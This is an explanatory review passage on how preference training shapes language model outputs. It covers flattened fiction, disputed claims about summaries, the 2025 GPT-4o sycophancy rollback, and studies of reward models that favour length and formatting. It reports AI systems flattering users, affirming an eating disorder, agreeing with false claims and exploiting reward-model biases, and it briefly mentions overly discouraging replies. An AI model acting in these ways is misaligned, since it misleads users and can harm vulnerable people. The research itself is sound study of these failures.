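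The base model's figures also need some caution, partly because it received only the beginning of the story, while the other models received an instruction to continue it. When the researchers gave the base model a similar instruction, its combined share of conflict and surprise fell from 79% to 69%, about a quarter of the difference between the base and SFT models. The base model's sentences in the *New Yorker* continuations averaged about 41 words, against 16 in the human endings, which suggests that some of its text was rambling.

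Shorter sentences may also exaggerate the measured effect of DPO. In the *New Yorker* continuations, the average sentence shrank from about 23 words after SFT to 16 after DPO, and a shorter sentence has less room to express an emotion. The researchers controlled for the number of sentences but not for their length. They tested two other sets, 230 stories that writers had produced from prompts in workshops and 100 from StoryStar, a public website. Sentence length barely changed between SFT and DPO in these sets, and the share of neutral sentences rose by only 2.4 and 1.1 points, compared with 8.1 in the *New Yorker* set. Surprise still fell in both, by 2.2 and 4.5 points.

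How flat the final model's stories look depends on the human writing used for comparison. Conflict and surprise together made up 41% of sentences in the human *New Yorker* endings, 26.5% in the workshop stories and 23% on StoryStar. The final model's figures were 21%, 19.5% and 17%. It wrote in nearly the same emotional register for all three kinds of story, so the gap with human writing was largest for the *New Yorker* stories. On StoryStar, its share of neutral sentences almost matched the human share.

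The researchers repeated the comparison with base and finished versions of Qwen2.5-32B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B. Training lowered the share of conflict and surprise in all nine combinations of model and story set. But on the *New Yorker* stories, the share fell only to about the human level, and on the other two sets Llama's share stayed at more than twice the human level. The drop from the base model is therefore fairly general, but ending up flatter than human fiction may be specific to OLMo.

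The strongest sign that preference training narrows fiction is in its style. The researchers measured how much style varied among the five continuations of the same opening. Supervised fine-tuning reduced this variation to 83% of the base model's level, and DPO reduced it to 37%. This test compares the model only with earlier versions of itself, so the result cannot come from comparing one model with thousands of human authors.

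Preference data can also narrow what stories are about. In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) sampled 20,000 stories from four current models using five prompts. Of these stories, 88.3% contained at least one of 11 words, including the names "Elias" and "Elara", "lighthouse" and "clockmaker". These words are uncommon in published fiction and pretraining text, but they found them in preference data that all four models had probably used. Stories of this kind were rare even there, so a small part of the data may have had a very large effect. The evidence is a match between the data and the stories, and removing the lighthouse stories and training again would be a firmer test.

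### The claim that the KL penalty flattens summaries

Krasitskii, Gelbukh and colleagues (2026) report in *Why Summaries Turn Neutral* that summaries lost emotional range, which they attribute to the KL penalty. They trained Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B to summarise Reddit posts and news articles that had a clearly positive or negative tone. They scored the summaries with a classifier and calculated the variance of the scores across the dataset. Variance measures only the spread of the scores, so it would not reveal a change in their average.

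| Training | β | Sentiment variance | Change from supervised model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | – | 0.210 | – |
| PPO | 0.05 | 0.184 | −12% |
| PPO | 0.10 | 0.121 | −42% |
| PPO | 0.20 | 0.073 | −65% |
| DPO | 0.1 | 0.168 | −20% |
| DPO | 0.2 | 0.152 | −28% |
| DPO | 0.5 | 0.141 | −33% |

Every preference-trained model had less variance than the supervised model, and the variance fell further below the supervised model's 0.210 as β grew. This is the opposite of the expected effect, because the supervised model is also the reference model, so the variance should return to 0.210 as β grows.

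The objective predicts that a stronger penalty (a higher β) preserves more of the emotion in summaries. Suppose half of the reference model's summaries are neutral, with a tone score of 0, and the rest are split evenly between −1 and +1, so the variance is 0.5. If the reward model gives neutral summaries a reward 0.2 points higher than the others, the formula for the best policy gives a variance of 0.02 at β = 0.05, 0.12 at β = 0.1 and 0.27 at β = 0.2.

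Krasitskii and colleagues argue that the penalty suppresses rare, emotional words. But the penalty is zero when the policy uses those words exactly as often as the reference model does, so it does not push the policy to use them less. A policy whose training stops well short of the optimum could differ from what the formula predicts, but the paper does not show that this happened.

The team's other evidence comes from tracing changes in the probability of emotional words to different parts of the training objective. They conclude that the KL penalty accounts for about 82% of the negative influence on these words. Their table gives negative shares of 58% for the reward model, 82% for the penalty and 75% for PPO's limit on updates. These add up to 215%, and each has a matching positive share that brings it to 100%. So 82% appears to be the proportion of the penalty's own influence that was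 negative, not its share of the total negative influence.

The same four researchers had published similar experiments two months earlier in *Multilingual Sentiment-Aware Text Summarization* (2026). With the same models and the same three values of β, they reported variances of 0.58, 0.51 and 0.44, and attributed 62% of the suppression to the KL penalty. Another table in that paper gives the variance after PPO as 0.121. The two papers may define variance differently, since the earlier one describes it as the spread of scores within a text, but that would not explain why the earlier paper contains figures on both scales.

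A small human check is more useful because it does not depend on the classifier or on β. Three people rated how much feeling each summary expressed in 50 pairs. The preference-trained summaries averaged 2.1 and the supervised ones 3.4, and the raters agreed reasonably well. This is weak evidence that the summaries became flatter. If they did, the reward model is a more likely cause than the KL penalty, because the reward is the part of the objective that moves the policy away from the supervised model.

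## Flattery in GPT-4o and other assistants trained on approval

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, hoping to make the assistant's personality more intuitive. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. Five days later, OpenAI announced in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had withdrawn the update, and described the new model's replies as "overly supportive but disingenuous".

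OpenAI gave a fuller account on 2 May in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). It said that besides flattering people, the model had validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. One user, pretending to have an eating disorder, asked ChatGPT for affirmations that celebrated hunger pangs and dizziness, and it supplied them, according to a Bloomberg report quoted in *The User Is Always… a Genius!*.

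By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before a conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

### What OpenAI established and what it only suspected

OpenAI trains ChatGPT with several reward signals at once, for qualities such as accuracy, safety and whether users like the reply. The April update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. It also changed how the model used fresher data and memory, the information ChatGPT keeps about a user from earlier conversations.

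A thumbs-up differs from a preference label because the user rates a single reply without comparing it to another. The user is also the person the reply flatters, whereas a hired labeller often judges replies to someone else's question.

OpenAI's "early assessment" was that each change may have contributed to the flattery. It believed that together the changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift. Memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, but the company had no evidence that it did so broadly. OpenAI did not publish a comparison of two models trained identically except for the thumbs signal, so nobody outside the company can say how much of the flattery came from that signal.

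Changes that look harmless separately could together make a model more flattering, as a made-up example shows. Suppose the main signal scores a flattering reply 0.3 points below a candid one, and each of three changes raises the flattering reply's relative score by 0.15. At β = 0.1, the formula for the best policy puts the odds of the flattering reply at 0.05 times the reference model's odds before any changes, 0.22 times with one change, the same with two, and 4.5 times with all three. Testing each change separately would give three models that still flattered less than the reference model.

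OpenAI's offline tests before release generally looked good, but none of its deployment tests measured sycophancy. The small group of users who tried the new model in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were more worried about its tone and style, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because users had responded well, and later said this was "the wrong call".

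The A/B test was a poor check on the new reward because both relied on user ratings. OpenAI's A/B tests track thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, so a model trained to earn thumbs-ups should do well in them whether or not its advice is good. The 2019 story experiments had a similar weakness because the same labellers supplied the training data and judged the results. Users can also like replies that affect them in ways they don't notice. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026), a review, describes experiments in which validation from a model changed people's judgements of responsibility and their intentions to repair a relationship, yet they preferred the validating model.

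After the rollback, OpenAI began adding sycophancy tests to its release process. It promised to treat problems of personality, reliability and deception as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B results look good. It planned to give hands-on testing more weight, let volunteers try some models early, and announce even subtle updates with their known limitations. In its first account, OpenAI had also promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction in the feedback it trains on. That would address the thumbs-up problem more directly, but it is much harder to measure than a click.

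### Earlier evidence that people and reward models favour agreement

Well before 2025, researchers had studied the mechanism OpenAI suspected. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested five assistants of that time, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. When a user replied to a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27%, with the largest drop in Llama 2. These assistants are now obsolete, but the study also examined the preferences behind them.

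The team took 15,000 pairs of replies from the helpfulness part of Anthropic's HH-RLHF. They had GPT-4 compare the replies on 23 features, such as how truthful or assertive they were, and fitted a formula to predict which reply labellers had preferred. Matching the user's views was consistently among the best predictors, though no single feature changed a reply's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points. Labellers also favoured truthful replies, other things being equal.

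For a more direct test, the researchers collected 266 misconceptions and wrote prompts in which a user states one and asks for comment. They compared a persuasive reply that agreed with the user against replies that corrected the mistake. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored the sycophantic reply above a plain correction 95% of the time. When the correction also explained why the user was wrong, the reward model usually scored it higher than the sycophantic reply. But on the hardest misconceptions, the sycophantic reply still scored higher 45% of the time. Human judges, who were not allowed to look anything up, also usually preferred the explained corrections, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder.

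In the comparison behind the 95% figure, each sycophantic reply was the highest-scoring of 4,096 drafts according to another reward model, while people had written the plain corrections without any such selection. The result shows that a highly polished falsehood can score higher than a plain correction, not that falsehoods score higher in general. But reinforcement learning also searches for high-scoring replies, so a policy could find polished falsehoods during training.

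Optimising against the reward model had mixed effects. When Sharma and colleagues used it to pick the best of up to 32 drafts, the chosen replies were less likely to adopt a user's wrong answer or repeat a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. But during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, the model repeated users' poem mistakes more often, and its feedback on a piece of writing depended more on whether the user claimed to like it. Some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began, so earlier training probably contributed.

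The team also made a "non-sycophantic" version of the reward model by putting a request for truthful answers before the conversation. This version selected less sycophantic replies than the standard one. In another test, the team told a model to be sycophantic and sampled 4,096 drafts for each of the hardest misconceptions. The draft the standard reward model scored highest was still sycophantic about 75% of the time, compared with about 25% for an ideal judge that always preferred the truth. Many sets of drafts therefore contained a truthful reply that the reward model scored below a sycophantic one.

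### When agreement is deserved

A preference for agreement does no harm when the user is right, so Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, rechecked three preference datasets and recorded whether each user's claim was valid. The table shows how often the preferred reply was the more agreeable one, minus how often it was the less agreeable one, in percentage points. Ties were the most common result in all three datasets.

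| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

The researchers, who work at Meta, conclude that the data do not show labellers rewarding flattery everywhere. On factual matters, much of the preference for agreement came from cases where the user was right. In the Community Alignment dataset, annotators from five countries showed almost no overall preference for agreeable replies.

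The Chatbot Arena column is more worrying for anyone who trains models on user feedback. Its labels come from members of the public voting on replies to their own prompts, much as ChatGPT users do when they rate a reply with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. These voters favoured agreement most strongly when a moral or interpersonal claim was invalid. In HH-RLHF, where paid workers were asked to imagine they had written the request, the gap was only 3.4 points. The difference between the two datasets fits OpenAI's suspicion about thumbs-up data, although they also differ in their prompts and in the models that wrote the replies.

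A reward model could learn the wrong rule even from justified agreement. If most users in the training data are right, "agree with the user" and "agree when the user is right" fit the labels almost equally well. Clymer and colleagues' tests had already shown how much a reward model's sycophancy can depend on its training data. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not train a reward model on any of the three datasets, so they could not say which rule such a model would learn.

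The researchers trained policies against an AI judge that followed written criteria. From a large catalogue, they picked 20 values that seemed likely to make a judge favour sycophancy, such as supportiveness and social harmony. Claude Opus wrote the criteria from instructions that didn't mention sycophancy, but its criteria for social harmony still rewarded replies that avoid contentious corrections "even when the user is factually wrong". For each value, the researchers trained one copy of Llama 3.2 3B with criteria that emphasised it and another with criteria that favoured its opposite.

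After 1,000 training steps, the copies trained to express the values agreed inappropriately with 39.9% of test messages, compared with 36.9% for their counterparts. A copy trained with a neutral judge did so with 37.9%. The difference between the pairs was small, but it was positive for all 20 values and grew steadily, from 0.3 percentage points at step 10 to 1.7 at step 500 and 3.0 at the end. For 20 values picked at random, it was positive for some and negative for others. Rewarding a pleasant quality can therefore increase sycophancy, but the effect depends on the quality and on how the developer describes it.

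### Training for a warmer tone

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested whether a friendly style can make a model less accurate even if nobody rewards agreement. They trained five models to sound warmer: Llama 8B and 70B, Mistral-Small, Qwen 32B and GPT-4o. They used supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example replies. This involved no preference labels or reward model, so the experiment does not test whether a reward model transfers to new tasks.

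The examples came from 1,617 real conversations with ChatGPT. GPT-4o rewrote the 3,667 replies in them. Its instructions, printed in the 2025 preprint *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, were to sound like the user's "closest and most supportive friend" while preserving every fact. The researchers then tested the original and warm models on general knowledge, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medicine, using questions with known answers.

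The warm models made more mistakes on every set of questions. The increases ranged from 4.9 percentage points on general knowledge to 8.6 on medicine, compared with original error rates of 4% to 35%. Most models reject the idea that coughing can stop a heart attack, but in an example on the Oxford Internet Institute's website, one warm model began by calling it "an interesting response". In another sample, a warm Mistral model was asked who resigned as leader of the Scottish National Party in July 2000. It apologised for an earlier mix-up and told the user "You're absolutely right", although the question as printed made no claim. The model wrongly named John Swinney, who succeeded the leader who resigned.

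The researchers also added sentences to the questions to express a feeling, an attitude towards the model or a mistaken belief about the answer.

| What the user adds to the question | Extra errors by warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 |
| Admiration or deference towards the model | 5.2 |
| Any of three emotions | 8.9 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A false belief | 11.0 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

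These estimates come from several statistical analyses, and in one of them the first figure is 6.8. The paper's abstract gives increases of 10 to 30 points, which must describe the worse conditions or models, since the average for ordinary questions is well below that range. Sadness had a large effect, while anger and happiness made no clear difference. A warm model that has learned to comfort people may be less likely to contradict someone who is upset, but the experiment did not test that explanation.

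### Whether warmth has to cost accuracy

Fine-tuning can damage a model regardless of the style it teaches, so Ibrahim and colleagues looked for signs of general damage. The warm models did about as well as the originals on a mathematics test and a broad multiple-choice test, except for Llama 8B, which lost 8.6 points on the multiple-choice test. The warm models also refused harmful requests about as often as the originals. Their replies were shorter, but adjusting for length only reduced the average increase in errors from 7.4 points to 7.0.

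In the best check, the team trained Qwen 32B, Llama 70B and GPT-4o on "cold" versions of the same conversations, with the replies rewritten to be direct, concise and emotionally neutral. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the original models' to 13 points lower. According to the preprint, GPT-4o made the cold replies by removing the warmth from the warm ones, so any factual mistakes it had introduced while adding warmth should have affected both the warm and the cold models. Corrupted training data is therefore an unlikely explanation for the gap between them.

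But a cold style is itself a change, and its directness may help a model answer factual questions, which could hide damage from the fine-tuning. In *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) addressed this by training models on the conversations with their original replies. They used three models of about 8 billion parameters, from the Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families, and nearly ten times as many conversations.

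Training on the original replies lowered accuracy about as much as training on warm ones. On the three factual tests that both studies used, accuracy across the three models fell by an average of 6.3 points with the original replies and 5.9 with the warm replies. Shi and colleagues attribute the loss to distribution shift, because long chats with ChatGPT are a poor match for short factual questions.

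This is a serious objection for small models, but it doesn't explain the cold control. If the conversations had caused the errors, the cold models should have made more errors too. The only model in both studies was Llama 8B, which had no cold version and was also the one that showed general damage. The tests also differed. Shi and colleagues made two of the three multiple-choice, a format in which the larger warm models in the earlier study also did well. On TriviaQA, the general-knowledge test that both teams kept open-ended, the warm Llama and Qwen models were each 4 points less accurate than those trained on the original replies, while the warm DeepSeek model was 9 points more accurate. Training versions of every model on warm, cold and unchanged replies would settle more than either study does alone.

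Shi and colleagues also trained the models on 4,803 examples chosen to resemble the tests. Warm replies now lowered accuracy on the three factual tests by only about half a point on average. Training on similar tasks may have raised accuracy, which could have hidden some of the harm from the warm tone. This time the team also had no version trained on neutral replies for comparison.

All three models trained to be warm scored 9 to 23 points lower on a test of whether a model contradicts its own stated beliefs under pressure. When the training replies were warm for emotional support but direct or firm elsewhere, one model's score rose by 20 points and the other two fell by 6 and 8. Friendliness apparently causes fewer problems if a model learns when it is appropriate.

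Experiments with prompts gave similar results. Telling GPT-4o-mini to be warm in every reply lowered its accuracy on TriviaQA from 73% to 62%. A prompt that asked for warmth only in response to emotional content gave the best score of the eight prompts tested. In *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026), researchers gave 13 open models personas that varied in agreeableness. Many of the models, notably Llama 3.1 8B, were more sycophantic with more agreeable personas, but some showed no link or were less sycophantic.

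Sad or desperate users also affect models less consistently than the table above suggests. Shi and colleagues put factual questions inside emotional messages and found that this made the models more honest in all six versions they tested. Medical reasoning got worse in five of the six. The original Llama model sometimes gave distressed users the details of crisis services instead of answering the medical question.

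Most of this evidence concerns imitation and prompts, but developers of commercial assistants also use reinforcement learning to reward tone. The same team tried this once, on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, with a reward based mainly on empathy. The model became more empathetic and slightly more sycophantic. It also became less honest and worse at recalling facts. This fits the worry about rewarding warmth, but it comes from a single run.

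### Sycophancy in the models of 2026

In the broadest recent comparison, Bhattacharjee and colleagues sent 3,298 messages to 14 models, including Claude 4.6 Opus, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each message contained a claim that the model should not simply accept. An AI grader counted a reply as sycophantic if it failed to challenge a claim that needed correction. It agreed with the majority of three human judges on 92% of a sample. Sycophancy rates ranged from 0.2% to 47.9%, with some Claude models close to zero. Because the researchers wrote the messages to provoke agreement, these rates do not estimate how often the models flatter people in ordinary use.

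The user's attitude mattered more than the importance of the subject. The models agreed inappropriately 34% of the time on average when the message suggested that the user did not want to hear disagreement, compared with 14% when the user seemed open to it.

The study is also relevant to OpenAI's suspicion about memory. Placing a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before the message raised the average rate of inappropriate agreement by 7.0 percentage points. The rate rose for all 14 models, by between 0.3 points (Claude 4.6 Opus) and 21.4 points (GPT-4o Mini). A profile of someone else had little effect, so the increase depended on the profile matching the user. The average increase shrank to 3.9 points when a long conversation about science and mathematics separated the profile from the message. The users were invented, and real memories may be sparser or less relevant than these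 profiles.

Results from different tests are hard to compare. Shi and colleagues had models choose between fixed answers, one of which matched the user's views, and GPT-4o Mini chose that answer at least 89% of the time under every prompt they tried. In the Meta study, no model's sycophancy rate without a profile exceeded 48%, including GPT-4o Mini's. Sycophancy also varies by subject. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* summarises a test in which users pressed ten models with increasingly insistent medical objections, and the models' resistance depended on the clinical task.

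Reducing sycophancy can make a model too discouraging. Anthropic's alignment assessment of Claude Sonnet 5 reports that sycophancy "markedly improved" compared with Sonnet 4.6, but that Sonnet 5 gave slightly more "wet blanket" responses, the company's term for replies that are excessively discouraging, dismissive or moralising.

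## Length, lists and emoji as learned preferences

A reply's length, bullet points and emoji are visible at a glance, while detecting flattery requires understanding the reply. Reward models easily learn surface features like length and formatting, and people often do prefer answers that have them. Problems arise when a reward model gives a feature more weight than people do, or rewards it on requests where it doesn't help.

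### How a slight preference grows

Suppose the longer answer wins 60% of comparisons in a set of preference labels, and length is the only thing a reward model has learned to detect. It minimises the pairwise loss by scoring the longer answer higher by a gap g, where σ(g) = 0.6:

g = ln(0.6 / 0.4) ≈ 0.41

The average loss falls from 0.693, when there is no gap, to 0.673. The reward model can make this small improvement without using the meaning of the text.

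Training a policy against the score then strengthens the preference for longer answers. At β = 0.1, the best policy multiplies the reference model's odds of giving the longer answer by 1.5¹⁰, or about 58. If the reference model writes long and short answers equally often, the best policy writes long ones 98% of the time, although labellers chose the short one in 40% of comparisons.

The 60% could mean that labellers slightly prefer longer answers to every question. It could also mean that long answers are clearly better for 60% of the prompts, such as requests for an explanation, and clearly worse for the rest, such as requests for a date. A reward model that detects only length learns the same gap in both cases. In the second case, it could predict labellers' choices much better by also using the prompt, but that is harder to learn than a general rule that long answers tend to win.

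The same arithmetic applies to any feature a network can easily detect, such as an exclamation mark or the word "goblin".

### How much of the reward was length

OpenAI's researchers had already had to adjust the results of their 2020 summary experiments for length. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, measured the influence of length on three datasets. WebGPT contains people's choices between answers to open-ended questions. Stack contains technical questions from Stack Exchange, and the answer with more upvotes counts as preferred. RLCD contains chat replies with artificial labels, based on whether a language model was prompted to write a good reply or a deliberately unhelpful one. For each dataset, the team trained a reward model, then used it to fine-tune a supervised model with PPO.

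| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of always choosing the longer answer | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Accuracy of the reward model | 61.5% | 70% | 80% |
| Correlation between its scores and length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average length before PPO (tokens) | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average length after PPO (tokens) | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of the reward gain explained by length | 98% | 47% | 73% |

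In the WebGPT dataset, people preferred the longer answer only 55.7% of the time. Yet among answers to the same question, the reward model's scores had a correlation of 0.72 with length.

To calculate the last row, the researchers sorted answers into bins 20 tokens wide and compared the scores before and after PPO within each bin. On WebGPT, the average reward rose by 0.82 points overall but by only 0.02 within bins. That estimate is shaky because few answers from before PPO were similar in length to those from after it. With a stronger KL penalty, which kept the answers shorter, length still accounted for 85% of a smaller gain. On Stack, the supervised model's answers were already close to the length limit, so PPO had less room to raise the reward by making them longer.

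The team then replaced the reward model with a formula that measures only length:

reward = 1 − | length / L − 1 |

L is a target length of 120 to 250 tokens, depending on the dataset. An answer of exactly L tokens scores 1, and an answer half that length scores 0.5. The table shows how often each method's answers beat those of the supervised model.

| Method | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
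| PPO with the learned reward model | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| PPO with the length formula | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Longest of eight supervised drafts | 48% | 57% | 52% |

The judges were language models standing in for people, and they may favour long answers. That can't fully explain the results, because on WebGPT and RLCD the longest drafts were longer than the answers from length-only training but did worse. Singhal and colleagues suggest that length-only training did better because the KL penalty discourages padding with repetition, so the policy had to reach the target length by writing more descriptive answers. Without the penalty, length-only training won just 53% of comparisons on WebGPT and 51% on RLCD. The experiment is therefore good evidence that these reward models offered little beyond what a length formula did, though it is only weak evidence that long answers are bad.

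None of the team's remedies worked on all three datasets. With a length penalty, the reward failed to rise during training on WebGPT and Stack. Another remedy balanced the labels so that the longer answer won no more often than the shorter one. On Stack, the resulting policy wrote much shorter answers, averaging 148 tokens, which beat those from standard PPO 57% of the time. But balancing reduced the WebGPT reward model's accuracy to 52.6%, and on RLCD the correlation with length barely fell.

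The reward models' scores on the training pairs may help explain why the bias is so persistent. In most pairs, the two answers received nearly equal scores. When the models scored one answer much higher, it was usually the longer one, even if the label favoured the shorter.

### Bold type, lists, emoji and exclamation marks

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) extended this work to formatting in *From Lists to Emojis*. In about 50,000 public votes from Chatbot Arena, the preferred answers averaged 192 words and the others averaged 160. People also tended to prefer answers with bold type, lists and exclamation marks, but not those with emoji or links. Since these votes compare whole answers, people may have preferred some of the formatted answers because their content was better.

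The researchers tested GPT-4 and several reward models more strictly. They took answers that contained a feature and removed only that feature, making 200 pairs for each feature. The table shows how often each model preferred the version with the feature.

| Judge | Bold type | Lists | Emoji | Exclamation marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 89.5% | 75.8% | 86.8% | 80.5% |
| FsfairX (reward model) | 95.5% | 68.5% | 15% | 28.5% |
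| OffsetBias (reward model) | 77.5% | 84% | 28% | 38% |
| ArmoRM (reward model) | 98% | 50.5% | 55% | 34.5% |

GPT-4 preferred text with each of the four features. All three reward models preferred text with bold type and without exclamation marks, but they differed on lists and emoji. ArmoRM, which scores several qualities separately, showed almost no preference on lists or emoji but preferred bold type in 98% of pairs. OffsetBias, a version of FsfairX trained further to remove other biases, had a weaker preference for bold type than FsfairX but a stronger one for lists.

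A reward model can learn to prefer lists or bold type from a small amount of data. Zhang and colleagues removed the examples with bold type or lists from a preference dataset, then added a few pairs that differed only in formatting, with the formatted version always marked as better. When these pairs made up 0.14% of the data, the reward model's preference for lists rose from 51% to 71.5%. At 0.7%, which was at most about 500 pairs, it reached 77.5%. The preference for bold type rose only from 57.5% to 61% at 0.14%, but reached 88% at 0.7%. A few pairs are probably enough because formatting is the only difference between the two answers, and the cleaned dataset contains no formatted answers that lost.

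The preference grew again during policy training. DPO increased Llama 3's use of bold type and lists, even when the labels came from the reward model trained only on the cleaned data. Online training, where the reward model scores new answers as the policy changes, had a stronger effect. One round with 20,000 prompts produced about as much formatting as offline DPO with 60,000.

Removing every pair with bold type or lists discarded 57% of the dataset and made the reward model less accurate on standard tests. The researchers had more success with a reward model that gives two scores, one for quality and one for format. Training pushes any correlation with formatting into the format score, which developers can then discard. This reduced the preference for bold type from 89% to about 55% with little loss of accuracy.

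### Comparing reward models with people

A judge that prefers lists 75% of the time is biased only if people don't share that preference. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) therefore showed people the same controlled pairs that they gave to reward models. They used 100 pairs each for length, list structure, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness.

To make each pair of answers, a language model first rewrote an answer to exaggerate one feature. For example, it turned a plain sentence about exercise and blood pressure into one about "hemodynamic homeostasis". It then rewrote the exaggerated version to remove the feature. The researchers compared the two rewrites with each other, not with the original, because rewriting can also change an answer in unintended ways, such as by correcting its grammar. Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided.

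The researchers calculated two numbers for each feature:

skew = share of pairs in which the reward model prefers the exaggerated version

miscalibration = share of pairs in which the reward model disagrees with the majority of people

The choices of four reward models, all trained on the same public data, differed from people's in 39.4% of pairs on average. For jargon and vagueness, they differed in more than half of pairs. On average, having more of a feature correlated negatively with people's choices (−0.12) and positively with the reward models' choices (+0.36).

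Lists were the exception. The reward models preferred the version with a list in about nine of ten pairs, but people preferred it about as often, and miscalibration was only 12.6%. With 100 pairs per feature, these figures are imprecise, but the difference between lists and jargon is too large to be noise.

The training data favored jargon only slightly. When just one of two responses used it, that response was preferred 54.4% of the time. By the earlier formula, this is a gap of 0.18 points, which would still multiply the odds of jargon by about six at β = 0.1.

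Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to repair the reward models with counterfactual examples. They took training pairs in which neither response had a feature such as jargon, used GPT-4o to add it to the worse response, and left the other response marked as preferred. Training on these pairs reduced average miscalibration from 39.4% to 32.5% and left scores on a general test almost unchanged. Miscalibration fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but by only 3.4 for length.

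It rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy. The reward models had not favoured either feature more than people did, so the repair overcorrected. The losing response had the feature in all the new examples, which trains a reward model to score lists lower even where people like them.

### When a preference for style is legitimate

A list helps someone following a recipe but would be out of place in a letter of condolence. A reward model that ignored format could not score the list higher in the recipe or lower in the letter, so it is not always right to aim for a model that prefers lists in 50% of pairs.

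The most direct way to tell a real preference from a misapplied one is to ask people to compare pairs of responses that differ in a single feature, as Bharadwaj and colleagues did. But averaging the results across all prompts can hide misapplied preferences. People might prefer lists for instructions and dislike them in stories, while a reward model scores lists higher everywhere. Researchers therefore need to compare people's preferences with reward models' scores on each kind of request. *RMGAP* directly tests whether a reward model adjusts to the request, using styles that each suit one prompt and not the others.

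Another approach is to test whether style outweighs correctness. Fein and colleagues accept that length may affect a reward model's scores, provided that it doesn't make the model score a wrong answer above a correct one. They used school mathematics problems, each with a wrong answer, a concise correct answer and a padded version of the correct one. The concise answers averaged 171 words and the padded ones 477.

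An older reward model usually chose the correct answer when it was padded, but did no better than chance when it was concise. Padding had the opposite effect on several leading recent models, making them less likely to score the correct answer above the wrong one. Their developers had selected the training data to remove the preference for long answers, and seem to have overcorrected.

Zhang and colleagues point out that optimising for even a legitimate preference can cause problems. If people choose the formatted answer 65% of the time, they still want the plain one in about a third of cases, but a strongly optimised policy may almost never write it.

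### Rankings that adjust for style

Chatbot Arena ranks language models by applying the Bradley–Terry formula to people's votes, so a model can rise in the ranking by writing longer or better-formatted answers. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) describes how the site's operators added style to the formula:

P(A beats B) = σ( s_A − s_B + g₁z₁ + g₂z₂ + g₃z₃ + g₄z₄ )

Here s_A and s_B are the strengths of the two models. The z terms measure how their answers differ in length, headers, bold type and lists. The g terms, estimated from the votes, measure how much each difference matters. Each difference is relative to the two answers' total, so 20 extra tokens matter much more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens than between answers of 500 and 520.

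Length had the largest coefficient, at 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold type. If the differences are in standard deviations, an answer that is one standard deviation longer has a 56% chance of beating an otherwise equal one. When LMSYS left length out of the formula, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111, so much of the apparent preference for lists was a preference for the longer answers that contained them.

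The adjustment moved GPT-4o-mini from sixth place to eleventh and Grok-2-mini from sixth to eighteenth, while Claude 3 Opus rose from sixteenth to tenth. But it cannot separate padding from useful detail, so a model that writes longer answers because it explains things better may lose credit it deserves. LMSYS acknowledged this and said it hoped to run randomised trials.

*Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (Chen, Chiang and colleagues, April 2025) added emoji and emotional tone to the formula. Positive answers did slightly better than neutral ones, but the coefficient for emoji was almost zero (−0.004), while the coefficient for length was still 0.238. This fits the earlier finding that people do not share GPT-4's preference for emoji.

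Other rankings now make similar adjustments, including the one in Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025). However, the effect of style depends on the task. The site, now called Arena, went back to the ordinary formula for its search ranking in August 2025 because style affected those votes differently, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026). In May 2026, it added terms to correct for two other biases in a new set of votes, in which people favoured the answer on the left and models from the company whose model had written the earlier turns of the conversation.

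### Tests and repairs in 2026

Newer tests for reward models include pairs in which the better answer has the plainer style. RM-Bench has a "hard" setting with such pairs, and *SteerRM* (2026) notes that many reward models score close to chance on it. *BiasReducer* (2026) introduces a test based on Arena votes in which people preferred the shorter or less formatted answer. Because the labels come from people's actual choices, the test does not assume that style should never matter.

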